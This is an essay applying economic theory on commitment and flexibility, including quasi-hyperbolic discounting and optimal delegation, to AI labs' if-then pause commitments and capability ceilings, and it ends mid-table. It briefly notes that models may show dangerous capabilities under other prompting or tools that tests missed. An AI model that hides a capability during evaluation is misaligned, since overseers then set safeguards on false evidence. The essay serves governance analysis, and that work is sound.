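# Commitment versus flexibility when the dangerous level of AI capability is unknown

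## Why a planner would bind itself, and why not completely

Commitment versus flexibility is a problem in economics about how far a planner should restrict its own later choices. A planner can gain by ruling options out in advance if it expects temptation, and by leaving them open if it expects to learn something. Most planners expect some of both, and economists worked out what such a planner should do mainly by thinking about people who save too little and governments that spend too much. AI developers and regulators face a version of the same problem when they try to decide in advance how capable an AI system may become before its developer has to stop.

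Suppose a company promises to pause development once its models reach some stated level of capability, and two years later its newest model reaches that level. The company has since learned a good deal, such as how the model behaves in tests and how well the safeguards hold up. It also badly wants to continue, because a pause costs money this quarter and the benefit (a catastrophe that doesn't happen) lies in the future. If the company continues, an outsider will have trouble telling whether it did so because of the new evidence or because it wanted to, and the company may have trouble telling too.

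It helps to treat the company as two parties, one at each date. The rule-writer is the planner at the earlier date, who chooses which later options to allow. The decider is the planner, or its successor, at the later date, who has the new evidence but also faces the temptation.

### How a plan comes undone

The usual formula for the temptation comes from Phelps and Pollak's *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* (1968), which modeled altruism between generations. Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) applied the formula to one person in conflict with their own later self, and named it quasi-hyperbolic discounting.

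An ordinary discounter weights the present and each later period by 1, δ, δ², δ³ and so on, where δ (delta) is a little below 1. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter uses the weights 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. The extra factor β (beta), between 0 and 1, reduces the weight on every later period by the same proportion and leaves the weight on the present unchanged; if β is 1, there is no reduction. Economists call this extra weight on the present "present bias", and because of it the planner does not keep plans it made in advance.

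The trouble comes entirely from β. When the planner compares payoffs at two future dates, β multiplies both and cancels out, but once the nearer date arrives, β multiplies only the later payoff. *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, a lecture by Laibson (2010), gives rough figures under which the planner discounts one more period of delay at about 5 percent when both dates are in the future, and at about 50 percent when the earlier date is today.

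The lecture opens with a choice between a 15-minute massage now and a 20-minute massage in an hour, and then offers the same choice for a week from now. If each minute is worth one unit of pleasure, β is 0.5, and δ is ignored over so short a time, next week's massages are worth 7.5 and 10, so the longer one is better. When the choice is for today, the values are 15 and 10, so the shorter one is better. Somebody who books the longer massage a week ahead will therefore want to switch when the day comes, even though neither massage has changed.

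A pause in AI development can have the same structure. Suppose that pausing means losing 6 units immediately but averts an expected loss of 10 units later, again with β at 0.5. For the rule-writer, both losses lie in the future and are discounted equally by β, so the pause is worthwhile because 10 is more than 6. The decider, who faces the first loss immediately, counts the 6 in full and the 10 as 5, and so continues development.

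More generally, the rule-writer wants a pause whenever its cost is below the loss it averts, while the decider wants one only when the cost is below β times that loss. If β is 0.5, they disagree when the cost is between half the averted loss and all of it. Outside that range they agree, and a rule makes no difference. Even a heavily biased decider will stop for a danger that is large and obvious enough, so a rule is needed only for intermediate cases.

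### Removing options and keeping them

Robert Strotz worked out what a planner should do about this four decades before Laibson's article. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), he asked whether a person who chooses the best spending plan today will still follow it later if tastes and income turn out exactly as expected. He found that the person generally will not, unless they discount all future dates at a constant rate, which is the case β = 1 in the later notation. For everybody else, the weight on a date depends on how far off it is, and that changes as time passes.

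Strotz saw two ways of coping. One is to choose the best plan among those the later self will actually carry out. The other, which he thought preferable under conditions of certainty, is to "precommit" by taking options away from the later self or arranging a penalty in advance. He opened his article with the lines from the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus orders his crew to tie him up, and to tie him tighter if he begs for release. His own example was having his university salary spread over twelve months rather than nine, although he could have earned interest by taking the money early.

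Strotz also remarked that people should expect to regret a precommitment when it constrains them, since otherwise it would have served no purpose. If the AI company strongly wishes to continue when it reaches the promised stopping point, the wish alone is no sign that the promise was a mistake, because the rule-writer expected that wish.

How much people want to bind themselves is harder to establish. Laibson pointed out that over two-thirds of the $28.5 trillion in domestic assets that American households held at the end of 1994 were illiquid assets such as pensions, houses and land, which owners cannot quickly turn into cash. He read such assets as commitment devices, but he granted that people also hold them for high returns and for diversification. Means of commitment are therefore plentiful, but we can't tell from this figure how many people hold a house or a pension in order to bind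 themselves.

Strotz thought the real puzzle was why people do not bind themselves more often. He attributed this to uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities, which makes people willing to pay for a wider choice later. He called this consideration one "of overwhelming importance", but his formal analysis left uncertainty out.

In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), David Kreps supplied a theory of that other motive by studying how a person ranks sets of options from which they will later pick one. A person has a preference for flexibility if they rank any set at least as high as every smaller set inside it. In Kreps's theory, two sets combined can be strictly better than either one alone, because the person may expect news before choosing. Someone who doesn't yet know whether pausing or continuing will look right prefers having both options to having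 either one alone, while someone who already knows they will pause gains nothing from also having permission to continue.

Strotz's planner may prefer the set {pause} to the set {pause, continue}, but Kreps's planner never will. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended Kreps's framework to a planner who prefers commitment in some contingencies. Such a planner acts as if it had coherent beliefs about the preferences it might later have, some of which it would rather not act on.

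In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2005) built their model of saving on preferences of this kind, starting from two benchmarks. If the planner expects temptation and no news, the best rule is full commitment, which leaves the decider a single permitted choice. The planner already knows the right choice, so any other option can only do harm. Full flexibility, with no rule at all, is best if the planner expects news and no temptation, because the decider wants what the planner wants and knows more.

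The pause example illustrates what happens between the benchmarks. Pausing still causes a loss of 6. This time, the evidence that arrives at the capability level is equally likely to be alarming, in which case a pause averts an expected loss of 10, or fairly reassuring, in which case it averts an expected loss of only 4. The rule-writer therefore wants a pause only in the first case. The table shows each arrangement's value to the rule-writer, compared with never pausing.

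| Arrangement | Alarming evidence | Reassuring evidence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full commitment to pause | +4 | −2 | +1 |
| Full flexibility, β = 0.5 | 0 (continues) | 0 (continues) | 0 |
| Full flexibility, β = 1 | +4 (pauses) | 0 (continues) | +2 |

With the biased decider, full commitment beats full flexibility here, but it captures only half of what an unbiased decider would achieve. If the chance of alarming evidence is below one in three, the promise to pause regardless has a negative average value, and the rule-writer does better with no rule, even with a biased decider. A strong bias therefore justifies a rigid rule only when alarming evidence is likely enough to make up for the pauses that turn out to be unnecessary.

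A weak bias may do no damage in this example. With β at 0.7, the decider counts the alarming loss as 7, which is more than 6, and pauses exactly when it should. Amador and colleagues found the same in their simplest case, with two possible pieces of news, but cautioned that the result does not hold when the news can vary continuously. Then even a very small bias means that some evidence warrants a pause but falls just short of the decider's threshold for pausing.

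### Evidence that an outsider can check

The rule-writer could avoid the dilemma in the table by requiring a pause if the evidence is alarming and permitting the company to continue if it is reassuring. That rule would yield the full +2 for any β.

A rule can depend on evidence if an outsider can check that evidence. Amador and colleagues argue that if an outsider could verify a person's changing needs, the person could sign a contract that sets the right amount to save in each circumstance, and temptation would not affect how much they saved. Commitment and flexibility conflict only because the decision-maker has evidence that others cannot check.

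Asking the decider for a report doesn't help. Suppose that the company must pause unless it declares the evidence reassuring. With β at 0.5 the company wants to continue in both cases, so it declares the evidence reassuring in both cases, and the rule amounts to full flexibility with some added paperwork. (The company need not be lying in any crude sense. People who want to continue can find reassurance in a mixed set of results.)

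Outsiders can verify only some of the evidence in AI development. They can rerun a standard test and confirm the score, but interpreting it is harder. Holden Karnofsky, in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, wrote that a model that seems to lack a dangerous capability in testing might display it when given different prompting, further training or more tools. Conversely, a model that seems to have the capability may have memorised similar tasks. Judging which of these has happened takes experienced people with time and access to the model, and most of those people work for the decider.

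So the rule-writer can base rules on evidence that outsiders can check. For the rest, it can only choose which options to leave open. That choice can still be useful. Amador and colleagues proved that in the savings problem, the best set of options always imposes a minimum level of savings.

### Who has the bias

β is the weight that the decider puts on later consequences relative to the rule-writer. Any steady disagreement between the two will produce it, so the model can apply to companies and governments even if they are not weak-willed.

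In the model of Amador and colleagues, the rule-writer values an outcome at θU + W, where U is the benefit of spending now, W is the benefit of what remains for later, and θ (theta) is private news about how valuable spending now is. The decider values the same outcome at θU + βW, where β is below 1. Amador and colleagues then reinterpret the model for a country writing a fiscal constitution. Citizens value public services at θU and private consumption at W, while the government in office multiplies the value of public services by 1/β. Multiplying the government's formula by β gives θU + βW and changes none of its choices. A government that is consistent over time but fonder of public spending than its citizens therefore behaves just like a saver tempted to spend now.

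Phelps and Pollak also originally applied the formula to different people, with one generation deciding and later ones living with the result. For AI, β could represent the difference between one government and the next, or between a company's board when it adopts a safety policy and its managers in the middle of a race. It could also represent an externality. A developer that would bear only half the harm from a catastrophe has a β of about 0.5 from the public's point of view, however far-sighted its staff may be.

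The disagreement does have to be steady, and it has to be about how much weight later consequences get. In the basic model, the rule-writer and the decider differ only in that weight and agree on what the news means. A successor who believes every danger is half as likely as the rule-writer thought would make the same choices as one who gives later consequences half the weight (a β of 0.5). But it is much less clear that the rule-writer should prevail over the first successor, who may be right about the danger.

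Strotz wrote that a person over time is in effect "an infinity of individuals", and that it is not clear which of them should be sovereign. He compared this to a family of brothers in which the eldest always controls the estate and each year the eldest dies. He suggested trusting people's judgment about their own future as long as none of the dates in question is close. This gives some reason to side with the rule-writer, for whom all the downsides are still far off, but it doesn't help when the rule-writer and the later decision-maker disagree about facts.

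### If-then triggers and the danger point

The standard form of a promise to pause in AI governance is what Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment calls an if-then commitment. The developer names a capability in advance, specifies the safeguards that any model with that capability would require, and promises to hold back deployment or development if those safeguards are not ready. Karnofsky helped to develop the idea in 2023, and by the time he wrote the primer, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published policies along these lines.

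An if-then trigger is a commitment to pause or add safeguards once a model reaches a stated capability or test result. Karnofsky calls the capability in the "if" part a tripwire. In his main example, the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The developer may deploy such a model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from extracting the advice, and must store it so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain it. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even store it. Karnofsky says this probably means pausing further development when warning signs appear.

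The trigger serves both motives. The developer has full flexibility until it reaches the tripwire, when it must either add the safeguards or stop. In the economic theory's terms, the trigger acts as a ceiling, which limits an action but leaves the choice free below the limit. Someone who thinks the dangerous capability is decades away gives up little by accepting the commitment. Karnofsky sees this as one of the trigger's advantages, since people who disagree about when the danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does.

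A pause trigger is harder to write than a savings rule because the rule-writer does not know the danger point, the capability level beyond which a catastrophe becomes possible. The tripwire is the rule-writer's estimate of that level. A tripwire set too high lets the developer pass the danger point unprotected, and one set too low imposes costly safeguards, or a pause, on models that pose no such threat.

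Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, acknowledges that his estimates are rough. He looks for capabilities with a nontrivial likelihood of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of causing more than $10 billion, and he describes the field's practice as making educated guesses and refining them over time. He allows for the uncertainty in two ways. His earlier primer suggests a buffer, so that safeguards are required once tests show that the tripwire capability is fairly near, before it is clearly present. *A Sketch* proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests of a capability that anyone could practically run, such as having a model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction. A model that passes might still be harmless in the real world, but no practical test would remain that could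 settle the question. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability and act accordingly.

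## The minimum-savings rule and how its level is set

Karnofsky's tripwires are based on educated guesses about where danger begins. In the simpler savings problem that Amador and colleagues solved, the rule-writer knows how strong the temptation will be and how likely each piece of news is, and so can calculate the best limit exactly.

### The model

A decider has an amount y to divide between spending now, c, and saving for later, k, so c + k = y. Savings earn no interest, which keeps the algebra short. The rule-writer first chooses which divisions to permit. The decider then privately learns θ, which measures how valuable spending now is, and picks one of the permitted divisions. An illness or a lost job could make θ high.

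The two parties differ only in the weight they put on W, the benefit of what is saved:

- rule-writer: θU(c) + W(k)
- decider: θU(c) + βW(k)

U rises with the amount spent and W with the amount saved, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. The rule-writer has to act before θ is known, so it maximizes its average payoff over the possible values of θ. Economists call a decider who has observed a particular θ a "type". A high type has a strong reason to spend, and a low type has a weak one.

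Dividing the decider's formula by β gives (θ/β)U(c) + W(k) and doesn't change how the divisions are ranked. The rule-writer would rank them the same way if the news were θ/β. A biased decider therefore behaves like an unbiased planner who has exaggerated the news, and most of what follows relies on this. With β at 0.8, the decider exaggerates by a quarter, so one whose true θ is 1 acts as if it were 1.25.

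Suppose, for example, that U and W are both natural logarithms, y is 1, and θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, so its average is 1. An unbiased planner spends θ/(1 + θ), and an unconstrained biased decider spends θ/(θ + β). When θ is 1 and β is 0.8, the planner spends half the money and the decider spends 0.556 of it.

### What the rule-writer can and cannot arrange

The rule-writer may permit any set of divisions, such as a single one, all those up to some level of spending, or two ranges with a gap between them. The set can even include divisions that throw away part of the money, so that c + k is less than y, which economists call money burning. Searching every possible set would be hopeless, so Amador and colleagues turned the question into a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) designs an arrangement for another (the agent) who knows something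 the principal does not.

The trick is to look for a schedule that lists what each type ends up with, c(θ) and k(θ), instead of looking for a set. Every set produces such a schedule, because each type picks its favorite division from the set. In the other direction, the rule-writer can bring about a given schedule by permitting exactly the divisions that appear in it, provided that no type prefers another type's entry to its own. That proviso is called incentive compatibility. In symbols, for every pair of types θ and θ′,

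θU(c(θ)) + βW(k(θ)) ≥ θU(c(θ′)) + βW(k(θ′)).

The rule-writer's ideal schedule fails this test. In the example with β = 0.8, the ideal entry for θ = 1 is to spend 0.5, but a decider of that type prefers the entry meant for θ = 1.25 and spends 0.556. Every other type up to 1.2 also chooses the entry meant for θ/0.8. Types above 1.2 would prefer to spend more than the largest entry on the list, 0.6, so they choose that entry.

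In most principal-agent problems, the principal can use money to keep the agent honest, as when an insurer charges less to customers who accept a larger excess. The savings model has no such transfers. The rule-writer cannot reward a decider for admitting that θ is low or move money from one type to another, so every division has to fit within the same y. Amador and colleagues left transfers out partly to separate commitment from insurance. They also pointed out that a person may be able to lock money away even if they cannot buy insurance against private needs.

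Without transfers, incentive compatibility leaves the rule-writer few options. Spending can never fall as θ rises, because higher types always want to spend more. Amador and Bagwell (2013), in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*, observe a tighter restriction. If the rule burns no money, the agent's action can rise smoothly with θ only where each type gets exactly what it would have chosen freely. Everywhere else, the schedule is flat or jumps.

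So the rule-writer can let a range of types choose freely, hold them all to one choice, or forbid a band of choices within the permitted range so that these types move to one side of the band or the other. It cannot let spending respond to θ while cutting everyone's spending by, say, a tenth, because deciders would anticipate the cut and act as if their θ were higher.

### Why the highest types end up together

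The first main result is that the best rule always pools the highest types, so deciders of those types make the same choice even though their evidence differs.

In the example, θ is never above 1.5. With β at 0.8, a decider whose θ is above 1.2 acts like an unbiased planner whose θ is above 1.5, which is outside the possible range. Amador and colleagues say that lower types "can make a case for their preferences". For example, a decider with a θ of 1 wants to spend what the rule-writer would want if θ were 1.25, and an outsider can't rule out that θ is 1.25. But if θ is 1.3, the decider wants to spend more than the rule-writer would want at any possible θ.

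Suppose that the rule-writer lets these top types spend freely. Type 1.2 spends 0.6, the ideal amount for θ = 1.5, and every higher type spends more. If the rule-writer deletes every option above 0.6, those higher types spend 0.6 instead, which is still at least as much as the rule-writer wants any of them to spend. The deletion therefore improves the outcome for every type it affects. Commitment and flexibility do not conflict at the very top of the range, because extra flexibility there would only add more overspending.

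The best limit is lower than 0.6, however. At 0.6, the pooled decider with θ at 1.5 spends the right amount, but all the others still overspend. Lowering the limit a little does almost no harm when θ is near 1.5, because small departures from the ideal amount matter little. In the other pooled cases, it reduces a significant overspend. The rule-writer should therefore keep lowering the limit until a further cut would do as much harm as good.

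This argument does not depend on logarithms or on the even spread of θ. Amador and colleagues proved that pooling at the top is part of the best rule for any smooth distribution with an upper bound, and they extended it to payoffs that do not split neatly into a part for now and a part for later. The extension needs higher news to tilt both parties toward spending. It also needs the bias to be strong enough at the top that some decider with less than the highest news is keener to spend than the rule-writer would ever be. (Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, later corrected an accompanying claim, that the best rule never burns money at the pooled choice.)

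The argument depends on θ having an upper bound, because without a largest possible need, any request could be justified. In a footnote, Amador and colleagues work out the case of a Pareto distribution, a curve with a long upper tail that economists often use for incomes. Under this distribution, the average of all values above any given level is a fixed multiple of that level. If the tail is heavy enough for the multiple to be 1.33, and β is 0.8, the average need among the deciders held back by a limit always exceeds what the limit allows, because they exaggerate by a factor of only 1.25. Raising the limit then always helps, so it is best to have no rule. If the tail is thinner and the multiple is 1.2, the average need among the deciders held back is always below what the limit allows, and the rule-writer should hold everybody to a single choice. The best rule therefore depends on the shape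 of the tail, which few rule-writers could hope to measure.

### Where the limit goes

Let θp be the cut-off, the lowest type that the limit holds back. Two conditions determine it.

The decider at the cut-off, θp, would choose to spend exactly the limit even if there were no limit. A decider with news θ acts like an unbiased planner with news θ/β, so the limit must equal what an unbiased planner would spend if the news were θp/β.

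The other condition comes from the rule-writer, who should be unable to gain by shifting the limit slightly. Lowering it helps where a pooled decider's true θ is too low to justify spending that much, and hurts where θ would justify more. Since θ enters the rule-writer's payoff in direct proportion, the gains and losses cancel exactly when the limit is right for the average θ in the pool. (Moving the limit also brings a few more types into the pool, but they were about to spend almost that amount anyway, so their arrival changes nothing at the margin.)

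If c̄ is the limit on spending and U′ and W′ are the values of one more unit of spending or saving, the two conditions are

(θp/β) U′(c̄) = W′(y − c̄)

E[θ | θ ≥ θp] U′(c̄) = W′(y − c̄),

where E[θ | θ ≥ θp] is the average of θ among types at or above the cut-off. Together they give the formula of Amador and colleagues:

θp/β = E[θ | θ ≥ θp].

The limit is what an unbiased planner would choose for the average pooled case, not for the neediest or the least needy decider who might reach it.

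In the example, the average of θ between θp and 1.5 is (θp + 1.5)/2. With β at 0.8, the formula becomes θp/0.8 = (θp + 1.5)/2, which gives θp = 1. Half of all types are therefore in the pool. Their average θ is 1.25, and an unbiased planner with that θ would spend 1.25/2.25, or 0.556. The rule-writer caps spending at that figure, so the decider must save at least 0.444.

| True θ | Rule-writer's ideal spending | Free choice, β = 0.8 | Spending under the limit |
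|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.385 | 0.385 |
| 0.75 | 0.429 | 0.484 | 0.484 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| 1.25 | 0.556 | 0.610 | 0.556 |
| 1.5 | 0.600 | 0.652 | 0.556 |

The rule-writer knows in advance that the rule will produce two kinds of error. A decider with θ at 1.5 has a real need to spend 0.6 but is not allowed to. A decider with θ at 0.75 spends too much, and the rule does not prevent this, because any limit low enough to restrain this decider would also restrain everyone with a better reason to spend.

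Even so, the limit is worth having. In this example, full flexibility falls short of the rule-writer's ideal payoff by an average of 0.0122, and full commitment, with everybody spending 0.5, falls short by 0.0218. Under the limit, the shortfall is 0.0072, about two-fifths less than under full flexibility. The rest remains because the rule-writer cannot see θ.

### When a plain minimum is enough

Pooling at the top settles what happens to the high types. A minimum-savings rule goes further, since it leaves every type below the cut-off completely free. A cleverer rule might do better by cutting holes in that free range or by burning a little money in it. Amador and colleagues found the exact condition under which no cleverer rule can, and named it Assumption A: the expression

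G(θ) = (1 − β)θf(θ) + F(θ)

must increase with θ all the way up to θp. Here F(θ) is the share of types at or below θ, and f(θ) is the density, which measures how thickly types cluster around θ. If the condition holds, a plain minimum is the best of all possible rules. If it fails, no plain minimum is.

The share F always rises, so G can fall only where the density drops quickly. With a smooth density, Assumption A amounts to

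θf′(θ)/f(θ) ≥ −(2 − β)/(1 − β).

The left side is the percentage change in the density when θ rises by one percent. The right side is −6 when β is 0.8 and −3 when β is 0.5, and it is never above −2. The density can therefore fall as needs grow, as long as it does not fall too steeply. In the example it does not fall at all, so a plain minimum is best for every β.

Suppose the rule-writer deletes a short stretch of options from the middle of the free range. Deciders who would have chosen an option in that stretch now move to one of its ends. Those who move to the lower end overspend less than before, and those who move to the upper end overspend more. The deletion helps only if the types near the lower end sufficiently outnumber those near the upper end, which requires a steeply falling density.

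The proof reaches the same condition another way, by attaching a shadow price to each type's budget limit. This price measures how much the rule-writer would gain if the limit were slightly looser. A plain minimum is optimal only if the running total of these prices over the free types equals G. Since shadow prices cannot be negative, the running total cannot fall, and neither can G. The condition is therefore necessary as well as sufficient.

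Any distribution whose density never falls satisfies the condition for every β. The exponential, log-normal, Pareto and Gamma distributions satisfy it for some of their parameters. When β is close to 1, almost every distribution satisfies it. A simple limit is therefore most likely to be the best rule when the bias is mild, even though having some limit is more valuable when the bias is strong.

To check the condition, the rule-writer needs the distribution of θ. Amador and colleagues note that if people have been choosing freely, the rule-writer can infer it from the spread of their savings, given U, W and β. Without a record of free choices, the rule-writer would have to ask people in advance what needs they expect to have, which Amador and colleagues concede is likely to be harder.

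### How the minimum moves with the temptation

A stronger temptation, meaning a lower β, calls for a higher minimum. When β falls, every decider exaggerates more, and some types that could previously justify their spending no longer can. The cut-off θp therefore moves down, and these types join the pool. They have lower needs than the types already in it, so the pool's average θ falls. The spending limit is set for that average, so it falls too, and the minimum level of savings rises.

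| β | Lowest type held back | Share of types held back | Cap on spending | Minimum savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.23 | 27% | 0.577 | 0.423 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 50% | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| 0.7 | 0.81 | 69% | 0.536 | 0.464 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 86% | 0.517 | 0.483 |
| 0.5 or less | 0.50 | 100% | 0.500 | 0.500 |

As β falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the spending cap falls by only about a tenth, but the share of types pooled at the cap more than triples. Setting the cap wrong by a few hundredths therefore changes what anyone may spend only slightly, but it can greatly change how often the rule constrains people.

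At a β of 0.5, the rule becomes full commitment. Even the decider with the weakest reason to spend, whose θ is 0.5, acts like a planner with a θ of 1, the population average. Every type wants to spend at least 0.5, which is also the amount the rule-writer would choose if it had to set one amount for everybody. If β falls further, the limit stays at 0.5, since the rule-writer never wants to limit people to less than the right amount for the average case. The choice of rule matters much more when β is this low. At 0.5, full flexibility falls short of the ideal by 0.115, more than five times the shortfall under full commitment.

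The strictness of the best rule depends on the size of the bias relative to the spread of the possible news, so a mild bias can call for a completely rigid rule if the decider will not learn much. If θ can only vary between 0.9 and 1.1, a β of 0.9 is enough for the best rule to hold everybody to a single choice. In the original example, the same β justified restraining only 27% of types.

Amador and colleagues found that the pooling result still holds when the strength of temptation varies at random and only the decider knows it, so the rule-writer need not know β exactly. The result also holds if the decider can resist temptation with mental effort, and the conditions for a plain minimum are then easier to meet. They showed in their 2003 working paper that the same rule is best in each period of a longer problem, as long as the number of periods is finite and each period's news is independent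 of the last. They avoided infinite horizons because a person's successive selves could then discipline one another through reputation, which allows many different outcomes.

A person can follow the rule without an outside authority enforcing it by putting the minimum into one of Laibson's illiquid assets, provided the asset earns the same return as their other savings. Under Assumption A, such an asset does as well as any scheme that only removes options.

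### The same limit in other settings

The same mathematics applies to problems other than saving. In the fiscal version, where the party in office values public services more than the citizens do, the minimum becomes a cap on government spending. Amador and colleagues conclude that a constitution should always limit government spending and that, under Assumption A, it needs no other fiscal restriction. They interpret minimum-schooling laws in the same way. The child values leisure more than the parent or the state would like, and only the child knows how much the leisure is worth. In a third version, which involves no paternalism, each household ignores the benefit that its well-kept house brings to its neighbors, so a planner may want to require a minimum of upkeep. Amador and colleagues tentatively suggest that housing codes might be an example.

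In *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005) independently derived the same kind of rule for a central bank that knows more than the public about the state of the economy. The bank wants what society wants, but inflation lowers unemployment only when it exceeds what people expected when they set their wages. Once wages are fixed, the bank is therefore always tempted to push inflation above what people expected. People foresee this and set their wages accordingly. In the paper's main example, a bank with full discretion ends up with higher average inflation and no reduction in average unemployment.

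Athey and colleagues' solution is to "legislate an inflation cap". Below the cap, the bank responds to its private information as it sees fit, and in states of the economy where it would like to go higher, it stays at the cap. In their 2003 working paper, they proved that, under a condition on the distribution of the bank's information, the best rule ignores the bank's record entirely. This is more surprising than the savings result because the bank acts repeatedly, so society could in principle give a bank that claimed an emergency this year less leeway next year. Economists had expected the best arrangement to be complicated for that reason. But any future punishment of the bank would also make society worse off, and when the condition holds, that harm outweighs the benefit of the bank's better behavior.

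The cap on inflation tightens as the temptation to inflate grows, until the bank has no discretion left. In the main example, this happens when the bank would want at least as much inflation as the best constant policy provides, even in the state that calls for the least. Savers likewise lost all freedom when the lowest type wanted to spend at least the amount suited to the average type. Athey and colleagues add that if the public can observe part of the state of the economy, the cap should vary with that part, though it cannot vary with information only the bank has.

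Economists now treat all of these as cases of the delegation problem, which Bengt Holmström defined in 1977. A principal faces an agent who is better informed but biased, and cannot pay the agent to act in the principal's interest. The principal therefore chooses a set of permitted actions and lets the agent pick among them. Holmström gave conditions under which a best set exists and worked it out in a series of examples. In most of them he assumed that the set was a single unbroken interval, because delegation commonly takes that form in practice. In 2008, Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek worked out whether an interval is in fact the best set when payoffs are quadratic, meaning that the loss grows with the square of the distance from the ideal action.

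Amador and Bagwell answered this question for a much wider class of payoffs, and the minimum-savings rule is a special case of their theorem. The cut-off formula generalizes too. Wherever the best interval pools agents at one of its ends, their average bias at that point is zero, so the action is right on average for those agents. They also consider an agent whose bias always pushes the action upward and does not depend on the private news. In a broad range of settings, a cap is the best rule for this agent if the density of the news never falls and the agent's payoff curves at most twice as sharply as the principal's.

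Amador and Bagwell apply their theory to trade agreements. Two governments negotiate before either knows how hard its own industries will press for protection. Each government later learns this privately and sets its tariff, ignoring the harm to the other country. The two governments together are the rule-writer, and each government acting alone is later the decider. Amador and Bagwell derive conditions, for several standard models of trade, under which the best agreement is a cap on the tariff. Members of the World Trade Organization negotiate such caps, known as bound tariffs, rather than exact rates. *Delegation Theory and the Delegation of Tariff-Negotiation Authority* (Bagwell and Amador, 2019) applies the same theory to the laws that have delegated authority over tariff negotiations within the United States since 1934.

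Many governments charge much less than their bound tariffs permit. Amador and Bagwell cite an estimate by Antoine Bouët and David Laborde that world trade would shrink by 9.9% if the major economies raised their tariffs to the bound levels. A government under little political pressure should choose a tariff below the cap, so this gap doesn't show that the caps are too loose to matter. Similarly, in the example with β at 0.9, 73% of savers save more than the minimum, even though the minimum is set at the optimal level.

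## From a savings floor to a capability ceiling when the danger point is unknown

A developer deciding how capable to make its next AI system is in much the same position as the saver, except that nobody knows where the danger point lies. The theorem of Amador and colleagues can accommodate this uncertainty, as a small model shows. The model is an illustration built on their theorem, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy, and not a published estimate of how much capability is safe.

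### The decision

The decider chooses a capability level x, on a scale that starts at zero. The benefit is ln x, so each doubling of capability adds about 0.69. If x is above the danger point, a catastrophe follows and subtracts 100 from the benefit.

Before choosing, the decider privately sees evidence about the danger point, without learning exactly where it is. A single number, M, summarizes this evidence. The danger point is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to M, so the chance that capability x crosses it is x/M. A higher M means a lower risk at any given capability. For example, a capability of 20 carries a 1% risk when M is 2,000 and a 0.5% risk when M is 4,000.

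As in the savings model, the two parties differ only in the weight they put on later consequences:

- rule-writer: ln x − 100x/M
- decider: ln x − β × 100x/M

At capability x, one more unit of capability is worth 1/x and adds 100/M to the expected loss. The rule-writer wants to stop where these are equal, at x = M/100, where the risk is 1% whatever M is. The decider counts only a fraction β of the added loss, so it stops at x = M/(100β), where the risk is 1% divided by β. If β is 0.5, the decider builds a system twice as capable as the rule-writer wants and runs twice the risk.

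The rule cannot simply require the developer to stop at M/100, because M stands for the evidence that outsiders cannot check.

### Recovering the savings model

Multiplying both payoffs by M gives M ln x − 100x for the rule-writer and M ln x − β × 100x for the decider. This is the savings model, with M as θ. Capability replaces spending, and the expected loss the decider avoids by holding back replaces saving. Reassuring evidence strengthens the case for more capability now, just as an illness strengthens the case for spending now.

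The multiplication affects the rule-writer, who has to average over all the values M might take, but not the decider, who already knows M and ranks the options in the same order either way. To undo it, the rule-writer must weight each state by 1/M, so that a state with M at 1,000 counts four times as much as an equally likely state with M at 4,000. The theorem permits such weights because, under what Amador and colleagues call the subjective interpretation, the distribution of θ combines how likely each state is with how much the planner cares about payoffs in it.

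A ceiling with free choice below it is the best possible rule if the weighted density does not fall too steeply as M rises. If all values of M in some range are equally likely, the weighted density falls by 1% for each 1% rise in M. The steepest fall the condition allows is at least 2% for any β, so the ceiling is best in this case.

### The ceiling and the harmonic mean

The ceiling holds back the decider when the evidence is reassuring, because that is when it wants to go furthest. Suppose the rule-writer raises the ceiling x̄ by one small unit. In each case where the ceiling binds, the extra capability is worth 1/x̄, and it adds 100/M to the expected loss. The rule-writer should stop raising the ceiling when the benefit equals the average added loss across those cases, which gives

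x̄ = 1 / (100 × E[1/M | M ≥ Mp]),

where Mp is the lowest M at which the ceiling binds. One divided by the average of 1/M is the harmonic mean of M. The best ceiling is therefore the harmonic mean of M over the cases where it binds, divided by 100. As in the savings model, the decider at the cut-off would freely choose exactly the ceiling, so Mp/(100β) = x̄.

The risk at the ceiling should average 1% across the cases where it binds, though it will be higher in some of them and lower in others.

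A harmonic mean is pulled toward the smallest values. Suppose the rule-writer must set one level when M is equally likely to be 1,000 or 4,000. The ordinary average is 2,500, but the harmonic mean is only 1,600, so the right level is 16. The risk is then 1.6% if M is 1,000 and 0.4% if M is 4,000, an average of 1%. A level of 25 would raise the average risk to about 1.6%, because each added unit of capability brings four times as much risk when M is 1,000 as when it is 4,000.

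The more remote case has little effect on the right level. If M were a million instead of 4,000 in the second case, the ordinary average would be about 500,000, but the right level would still be just under 20. So if a single level has to cover both cases, being almost certain of safety in one can at most double the level that the other would call for alone.

### A worked example

Suppose M is equally likely to take any value from 1,000 to 4,000. The harmonic mean of M above a cut-off Mp is then (4,000 − Mp)/ln(4,000/Mp), and setting this equal to Mp/β gives the best ceiling for each β.

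| β | Lowest M held back | Share of cases held back | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 3,000 | one third | 34.8 |
| 0.69 | 2,000 | two thirds | 28.9 |
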